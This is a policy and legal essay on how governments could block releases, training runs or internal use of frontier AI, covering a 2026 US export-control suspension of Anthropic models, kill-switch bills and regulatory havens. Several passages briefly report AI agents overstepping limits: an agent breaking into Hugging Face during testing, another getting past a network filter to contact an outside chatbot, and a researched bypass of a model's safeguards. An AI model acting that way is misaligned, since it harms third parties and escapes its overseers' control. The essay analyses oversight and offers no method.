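On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

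The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if the general rules don't require one. According to Just Security, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

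The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests also come from other companies' software rather than from a logged-in person. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

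The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the directive, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over what it considered a narrow flaw. It later tested other models and found that less capable ones could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's unpublished reasoning. Mayer Brown thinks the department's fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

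On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more requests that were harmless.

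The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the controls as withdrawn in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. The department thus used a licence requirement to reach a settlement, and no licensing system resulted.

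### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights. The letter is therefore open to the objection lawyers later raised against the November rule on renting chips, that Congress had not yet granted power over remote access. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department still had its own advice to the contrary,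 in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on its website.

According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the military-intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries and so does not match an order against all foreign nationals. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more favourable to the government, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. The 2018 Act looks like the better ground, since its provision on emerging technology does not depend on a list of adversary countries. It would still have to cover access as well as transfer.

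Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose start-up, which makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers (*MLex's Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 (2026)*). According to TechSpot, the company claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Lutnick withdrew the controls about a week after news of the suit, so the court probably had little left to decide.

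In June the legal doubts made no practical difference, because the company obeyed within hours, before anyone argued about them. The doubts would matter more to a company that stood to lose a model for years.

The order was also poorly suited to protecting other countries. It did not bar an American hacker from using Fable 5 against a hospital in Norway, but it did bar the hospital's Norwegian staff from using it in defence. A company that had checked its customers' passports beforehand could have kept selling at home, and Anthropic's American employees could have kept using both models internally. Such an order might slow a training run, because many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, but it would not stop one.

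### Other American powers

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI under which developers may give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* stresses that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly avoids creating a licensing regime. The order therefore gives officials no power to block a release or a training run.

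Informal requests have achieved more than the order's text would suggest. On 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the developer as OpenAI and names its GPT-5.6 model. This was two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that it might receive a similar letter if it refused.

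The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more formal authority. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted to make a laboratory supply something, but the Act contains little about stopping a laboratory's work.

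The Defense Production Act's allocation power comes closest to letting the US government stop a training run. During the Korean War the government used it to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. A president might try to assign data-centre capacity to defence work and away from a training run. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government has barely used this power since the 1950s, and that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority under ambiguous statutes. He also doubts that the Act clearly allows the government to make a company retrain its model without safety restrictions. An order to retrain a model to make it safer would meet the same objection, since it too demands a product that the company does not make.

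The Act may be more useful for finding out what a laboratory is doing, because another part of it lets the president demand reports and inspect premises. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on their training, a requirement that Trump later revoked. Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden exceeded the statute, because Congress wrote it to secure the supply of goods, not to regulate future risks. That criticism has some force, but the text supports a demand for information better than an order to halt work.

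Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law signed at the start of that month extended it until the funding ends, on 11 December 2026 at the latest (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A* summary). Trump was still using the Act on 22 October, to support oil production (*The Straits Times*, "Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining"). A House bill would renew the Act until 2031, but would let the president use its priority powers, including on an AI lab, only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

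The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut off an AI lab's foreign customers or investors, but it is poorly suited to stopping a wholly domestic training run. The act also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A lab would probably argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

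The US Constitution limits what a president can do without Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute authorised it. The First Amendment's protection of free speech may also apply. In 1999 a federal appeals court found that export controls on encryption software restricted its author's speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether training an AI model is protected expression. A temporary halt on clear evidence of danger would be easier to defend than a general ban, but a company could ask a judge to suspend either within days.

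State laws do not fill the gap. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules, finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, which focus on published safety plans and risk assessments. California's current law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws would help officials learn that something had gone wrong, which is useful evidence for a foreign government, but none sets up a system for halting a run.

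### The proposed kill switch

In July 2026, House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee.

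Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yet the bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, if they cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train and earned at least 500 million dollars in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore give the government strong power over products on sale but almost none over internal use, where a dangerous system would appear first.

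The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, but Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in kill switches, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

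### China, the European Union and Britain

China has the most direct control over releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China fall outside those measures, so China does not require a general licence for training either.

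Chinese officials need such a licence less than American ones do, because they have other ways to put pressure on companies and their managers. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi. Officials can also use exit bans to keep executives in the country, and newspapers reported in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers against travelling to the United States. A Chinese court would probably not overturn an order to stop a training run. Beijing has the least control after a model is released, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

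The European Union can act against its own developers, such as France's Mistral, under the same AI Act it uses to fine foreign ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

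Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no law that lets ministers block a model's release. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The government can block or unwind company takeovers on national security grounds, but that power does not cover the models a company trains. In a serious emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though no government has used that part of the Act. The regulations would lapse after 30 days unless renewed.

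| Government | Blocking a release | Stopping a training run | Stopping internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Done in June 2026 through export controls, on disputed authority | No clear power; allocation of computing capacity is untested | No clear power; export controls reach foreign staff |
| China | Registration and suspension of public services | No general licence, but strong informal control of companies | The same informal control |
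| European Union | The Commission can require restriction or withdrawal | Largely exempt before release | Largely exempt before release |
| Britain | Voluntary testing only | Emergency regulations | Emergency regulations |

### Enforcing an order

A government with the legal power to stop a laboratory must also know what to stop. The June order shows how hard that is. The Commerce Department learned of the bypass from another company's researchers, acted within days, and then spent more than two weeks working with the restricted laboratory to examine the problem. The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a House bill would give CAISI 100 million dollars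 a year from 2027 to 2029. That would pay for many experts, although laboratories can usually pay them far more.

Officials have less information about training than about finished models. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation before release, and no federal rule currently requires developers to report large training runs. Cloud companies could supply some of the missing information, and an order to them might stop a run faster than an order to the lab.

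A company's internal use of its AI is the hardest kind to observe, even for the company. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that depended on OpenAI's reports could not have learned this sooner.

Whether an order can work depends on who holds copies of the weights. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues in a critique of the June order that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints (R Street Institute). This objection holds for published weights, but Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Those servers were a chokepoint, which is why the model went offline in one evening. If Anthropic had published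 the weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing.

### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories can stop work quickly when they choose to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a two-week pause from some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

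OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference [running a trained model] with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

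Within about two months, OpenAI held back training runs, restricted internal use and cancelled a release. It could do so because its managers knew which runs to stop and had the staff to stop them. These decisions show that a halt is technically possible, but they are weaker evidence that a government could impose one against a company's wishes. OpenAI chose the scope of its pauses and when the August one should end. It also had its own reasons for caution after its agents had attacked another firm.

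### Willingness

The American government has not tried to make such pauses mandatory. On 29 September 2026, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration prefers. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found no consensus in Congress for anything stronger.

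The accord gives other countries no right to complain, but it could still help a foreign government a little. An auditor's report might give that government evidence of danger, if the company or the White House shared the report, and a broken promise would be embarrassing.

The US government does sometimes restrain its companies. In June it shut off a leading product three days after release because it feared what foreigners might do with it. Danger to people abroad has not yet led to a comparable order. The government's willingness to intervene therefore depends on whose security is at stake, and a foreign government that wants a project stopped is more likely to succeed if it can show that the project also threatens the host country.

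### Unable, unwilling, or able but slow

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine treats states that will not stop a threat on their territory the same as states that cannot. For AI projects, it is more useful to separate these two groups and to add a third, states that are willing to act but do so late.

No government can recall published weights. A host government may also be unable to stop a training run because it has no inspectors, no information about its data centres or no statute. Lacking a statute is a weak excuse, because the 1872 *Alabama* award held that Britain could not justify its lack of due diligence by pointing to gaps in its own law. A host that cannot stop a run needs help more than threats.

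The United States is mostly unwilling to stop its AI labs from training models or using them internally. Its legal powers to do so are doubtful. Congress could grant better ones, but the president opposes binding rules. China has enough power over its companies to stop a training run, but it does not appear to have stopped one for safety reasons.

The European Union can act against a problematic release, but slowly, because the Commission must normally gather information and hear from the provider before it restricts a model. The United States would also be slow under the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives the responsible department 90 days to write its rules and companies 15 days to report an incident, long enough for an AI agent to attack many networks.

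A foreign government can test whether a host is slow or unwilling by asking it to request a short voluntary pause from the laboratory while the host's officials examine the evidence. The host needs no new law to do this, just as Washington requested a limited release of GPT-5.6. After the pauses of 2026, neither the host nor the laboratory could plausibly say that this was impossible. A host that requests the pause at once but needs months to issue an order is slow, while one that refuses to make the request is unwilling.

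## Can AI companies escape restraint by moving to another country?

A government that restrains an AI company may drive it to a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that attracts firms by offering weaker rules or enforcement. If AI developers could easily move to one, pressing a host state to restrain a dangerous project would only relocate it, and the state's officials could reasonably refuse to give up an industry for nothing. Shipowners, wealthy depositors and crypto exchanges have all tried to escape regulation by moving, and other governments found ways to limit this.

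### Ships, money and crypto exchanges

On the high seas, a ship is governed mainly by the state whose flag it flies. Many owners register their ships in a country with which they have little other connection, so that they can pay less tax, hire cheaper crews or face lighter rules. This is called flying a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers at the start of 2026, while owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). To Vima reports that only 562 of the 5,124 ships under Greek control flew the Greek flag in January 2025.

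Shipowners can register their ships in another country, but the ships must still deliver their cargo to a port. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil on the coast of Brittany, and in 1982 European governments agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever their flag. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 refusals of access in 2025. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 874 repeat inspections and found that the number of faults fell by 63 per cent at the next inspection.

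Inspections also gave the large registers a commercial reason to improve, because inspectors check ships from badly performing flags more often. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are now all on the Paris MoU's White List of better flags. From 2023 to 2025, about 4 per cent of inspections of Liberian ships led to a detention, compared with 32 per cent for ships from Cameroon. Some owners still escape control, and the Paris MoU complains of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and of ships flying false flags. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, plans only non-mandatory guidelines on registration, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

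Offshore finance moves legal ownership abroad, but the owner usually stays at home. Someone living in Paris can own a company in the British Virgin Islands that holds an account in Singapore, and still be within reach of the French tax office. The offshore bank also needs other banks to handle its payments in dollars and euros.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses that dependence on other banks, and its monitoring of countries could serve as a model for a safe-haven duty on AI. Its first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands and Liechtenstein. Both changed their laws and came off it in 2001. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows that the British Virgin Islands and Monaco were on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in June 2026. Monaco has since come off, according to *International cooperation* (2026),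 a page from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

Grey-listing imposes no sanction by itself. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that it works by telling banks and investors which countries are risky, so that they may restrict lending there. Estimates of the effect vary. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026) finds that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that a country recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after it leaves the list. Blacklisting may also attract investors looking for lax rules, which the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* describes as a "stigma paradox".

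Crypto companies had even less to move. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that sellers of new digital tokens could respond to an American enforcement warning in July 2017 by shifting their sales to Europe because anyone online could buy a token, so relocating cost little. Binance, which became the largest crypto exchange, started in China in 2017, left for Japan within months, announced a move to Malta and later claimed to have no headquarters at all. But it wanted American customers, and in November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay more than four billion dollars.

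The FTX exchange moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021 and collapsed a year later. The Bahamas arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and extradited him to the United States. Control of a large market helped the United States enforce its laws against FTX, but only after years of violations and billions of dollars in customer losses. A government may not be able to wait that long to restrain an AI company.

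### What a frontier developer would have to move

Other governments limited each of these escapes by controlling something the business still needed, such as a port, a dollar account or customers. A frontier AI developer needs more from other countries than a shipowner or a crypto exchange does.

| Input | Can the company move it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | In small batches, sometimes by smuggling; a whole fleet could not leave unnoticed | The United States through export law; Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands through manufacturing |
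| Power | No | The host government and its grid operators |
| Buildings | No, and new ones take a year or more | The host government and local planners |
| Staff | Yes, if they are willing | The state they leave, if it restricts travel, and the state that grants visas |
| Capital | Quickly, but through banks | The home state, and the United States for dollar payments |
| Customers | No | The government of each market |

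Most small countries could not supply enough electricity to be havens for frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. A haven would therefore more likely be a large energy exporter than a Caribbean island.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US government could probably stop an American developer from moving beyond its reach. The president could treat the removal of chips from the country as an export and refuse a licence. He could also use emergency economic powers to block transfers of money, property and model weights to foreigners. A frontier company would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. If the company abandoned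 its chips and started again abroad, the government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied it.

This argument is convincing about chips and money but weaker about people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed out that France's Mistral hires staff from American laboratories and buys American chips without objection from Washington. The post's author agreed that staff could probably leave, but not that they could take the company's intellectual property. Weights are easy to copy, so in practice that limit depends on fear of prosecution and on how well the company guards them. Redwood Research thinks others would notice a very capable model that appeared without a large training run.

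### What companies have done

Moving a company's legal seat to another country is the easiest kind of move and achieves the least. It might free the company from its home state's company law, but not from the laws of the countries where its engineers, computers and customers are. The start-up Manus, which builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. China's commerce ministry still decided to review the sale.

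Moving a company's staff abroad takes longer than moving its legal headquarters, but has more effect because the new host gains power over the people who know how to build the model. A developer can also train a model abroad without moving either, by renting computers there, though American licensing rules still apply to many of the chips. No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape safety rules.

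Threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the draft EU AI Act risked "overregulating" and suggested that the company might leave Europe. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that two days later he wrote that it had no plans to go. The Dutch communications company Bird did announce that it was leaving the EU, but Heise's *Bird leaves EU* reports that it planned to keep paying Dutch tax and maintain a European office. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) lists AI rules among several reasons some start-ups were leaving Colorado. Neither the Bird example nor the Colorado one involves a company that trains frontier models.

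Companies have more often kept a product out of a market than moved to another country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of them later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no such cases in the first five months of 2026 among models released to the public.

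A company can avoid one market's rules by withholding a release there, but it loses its customers in that market. Withholding the release does not help a government worried about the training run, which goes ahead elsewhere.

### Havens on offer

Governments compete for AI companies mostly by offering land, electricity and legal certainty. Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer data centres faster planning decisions and better access to power. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law would change which country's law governs a data centre, but the data centre would still be regulated.

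Other schemes relax rules temporarily. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that Utah can ease its requirements for companies that test AI products under an agreement with the state. The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop systems under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that firms will pick the national sandbox that looks least strict. These schemes were designed for testing particular products, and none guarantees that a company may train a frontier model without oversight.

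The idea of a data haven at sea is older than the AI industry. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began hosting servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claim independence. It had closed by 2008. In 2023 a group called Del Complex announced, as an art project, a barge in international waters that would hold 10,000 Nvidia chips beyond the reach of AI regulation. Microsoft kept 855 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, but this was an experiment in British waters, and the company has since dropped the idea.

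Companies have larger plans for data centres in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google has announced two test satellites for early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The data centres built in orbit so far are far too small for frontier training.

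States have jurisdiction both at sea and in orbit. A coastal state has jurisdiction over commercial platforms up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and a ship beyond that remains under its flag state. An AI company could operate a barge under a flag of convenience, as some badly regulated tankers do, but the barge would still need chips, fuel and repairs from some country's port. A satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. The Outer Space Treaty also makes states responsible for private activities in space, so moving a training run to orbit would make it easier to hold a state responsible for it.

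### Do rules race down or up?

Pessimists expect countries that compete for an industry to keep weakening their rules in a race to the bottom. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing a location for its weak rules, will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the warning and disputes the assumption that safety oversight slows development so much that a country must sacrifice it to keep up. It also argues that the picture of China as an AI "wild west" is largely a myth, and China's registration rules for public AI services support this.

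Some evidence fits the pessimistic view. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries with larger AI industries, such as Japan and Singapore, prefer voluntary rules, while Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are drafting binding ones. This may be because governments fear losing their companies or because those companies lobby better, but the study does not establish the cause. A company's threat to leave can also weaken a law even if the company never moves, so the small number of departures does not disprove a race to the bottom.

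The opposing view is that large markets pull standards up, because a company that wants their customers must follow their rules and may find it cheaper to apply those rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The EU's AI Act covers some foreign providers "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", according to a recital quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). California's AI laws also depend on where the user is. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable.

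For products on sale, the evidence favours the optimists, though the delayed releases in Europe show that a company can treat one market differently instead of raising its standards everywhere. The pressure to raise standards is much weaker for training and internal use, because a company can run experiments without foreign customers. A race to the bottom is therefore most plausible for these activities, which are also the ones that worry other governments most.

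### Why cheaper training matters

Chip controls work best while dangerous models need enormous numbers of chips to train, and better training methods keep lowering that number. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

Suppose a model that other governments consider dangerous takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. On the assumptions used earlier for rented chips, a cluster of 750 H100 chips, roughly the threshold in the American rule on remote access, would need more than ten years to train it. After four years, the computing power needed would have halved six times, to 1/64 of today's amount, and the same cluster could train the model in about two months. One smuggled batch of 3,000 chips could do it in about two weeks.

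Belfield argues that states cannot easily evade controls by stockpiling, because chips go out of date so quickly. That is true for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but not for a group that only wants to reach a fixed level of danger, because old chips will eventually be enough. The eight-month estimate describes the past, and progress may slow. But chip controls probably give governments a few years to improve their defences, not permanent protection.

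### Closing the exits

Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be regulating frontier training properly. The scheme would develop in four steps:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records each transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
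2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal.
4. Members stop supplying countries that stay outside the system.

The agreement's great advantage is that only a few countries need to join at first. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and none of these countries would gain much from equipping what Belfield calls a "compute haven" that undercut its own companies. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and that excluded states could resent it as a club of the privileged. It would also be far less effective against the countries where frontier AI is made. China is developing its own chips,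 and the United States is unlikely to cut off its own companies because an international agency has criticised US regulation.

A list of non-cooperative jurisdictions would be quicker to set up, since it needs no new treaty. Cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers could treat a listed country as risky, as banks do with the FATF's lists. But the listing body would need enough inspectors to be credible, and it would have to resist pressure from powerful members. In 2016 the FATF found serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies, yet it has never listed the United States. Just Security also reports that grey-listing has led donors and banks to slow or stop payments to whole countries, which has hurt civic groups that had nothing to do with the problem. An AI list should therefore name particular data centres or companies where possible, and countries only when their governments refuse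 to act.

The remaining proposal is to make access to a market depend on the host state's rules as well as on the product. Aviation offers a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation regulators, and after it downgraded Mexico's in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in 2023. The EU could admit AI models only from countries that inspect large training runs. Such a rule would give companies a reason to lobby their own governments for better oversight. It might conflict with trade law, because it would treat identical products differently by origin. It also would not affect a model that nobody sells.

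Shutting out a foreign model also requires a market that can do without it. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic switched off its newest models in June 2026, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. It adds that Europe has no frontier developer except Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. The EU could shut out a model from a small haven with little harm to itself, but refusing American models would hurt its own hospitals and businesses before it changed US policy.

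## Does punishing a host government make it restrain private actors?

Other governments can punish a host state by shutting it out of their markets or by using tariffs, sanctions or air strikes. The host may then restrain the private actor, but it may also deny the problem, retaliate, or find that it cannot control that actor.

### When restraint pays for the host

The earlier condition for a host to act, *C* < *s*(*q* − *r*)*P*, assumed that the company would certainly go ahead if the government did nothing. In reality companies sometimes drop projects for their own reasons. Let *r*₀ be the chance that the project goes on if the host leaves it alone, and *r*₁ the chance that it goes on despite the host's restraint. As before, *P* is the cost of the punishment to the host, *C* is the cost of restraint, and *q* is the chance that the threatening state carries out its threat if the project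 goes on. A host that does nothing expects to lose *qr*₀*P*, while one that tries to restrain the company expects to lose *C* + *qr*₁*P*. Trying is the better choice when

*q*(*r*₀ − *r*₁)*P* > *C*.

This assumes that the host escapes punishment if the project stops. If the host might be punished anyway, it should subtract the chance of that from *q*, as in the earlier version.

The host's reason to act depends heavily on its control over the company. With invented values of 0.5 for *q*, 0.9 for *r*₀, 0.3 for *r*₁ and 100 for *P*, the left-hand side is 30, so the host should act unless restraint costs more than that. A weak host might only manage to lower the chance from 0.9 to 0.8. Its left-hand side would be 5, so it should act only if restraint costs less than 5. The threatening state would have to raise the punishment from 100 to 600 to give the weak host as much reason to act as the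 strong one. Technical help might be easier. If foreign inspectors helped the weak host get *r*₁ down to 0.5, the left-hand side would rise to 20 with the punishment still at 100.

The threatening state can also promise a benefit *R* if the project stops. The host should then act when (*r*₀ − *r*₁)(*qP* + *R*) > *C*. With *R* at 50, the left side doubles to 60 for the strong host, because a certain reward of 50 is worth as much as avoiding an even chance of losing 100. For the weak host it rises only from 5 to 10, because its efforts may not stop the project.

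Lost business is only one of the burdens on a government that restrains private actors. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War*, which studies governments that have to enforce agreements on their own people, counts the expense of monitoring and policing, as well as what a government loses if people break the agreement anyway, including its reputation at home and abroad for being able to keep its promises. A weak host may therefore prefer to promise nothing, because trying and failing in public can be worse than not trying.

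### Research on armed groups

The best evidence on host control comes from Pearlman and Atzili's 2018 book on Israel's dealings with Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority from 1949, which expands their 2012 *Security Studies* article on "triadic deterrence". Their research began with the 2006 war, when Israel bombed Lebanon and demanded that its weak government stop Hezbollah, a strong armed movement. For each host regime, they examined its unity, the capacity of its institutions and its relations with the armed groups, and whether Israeli pressure led it to restrain them.

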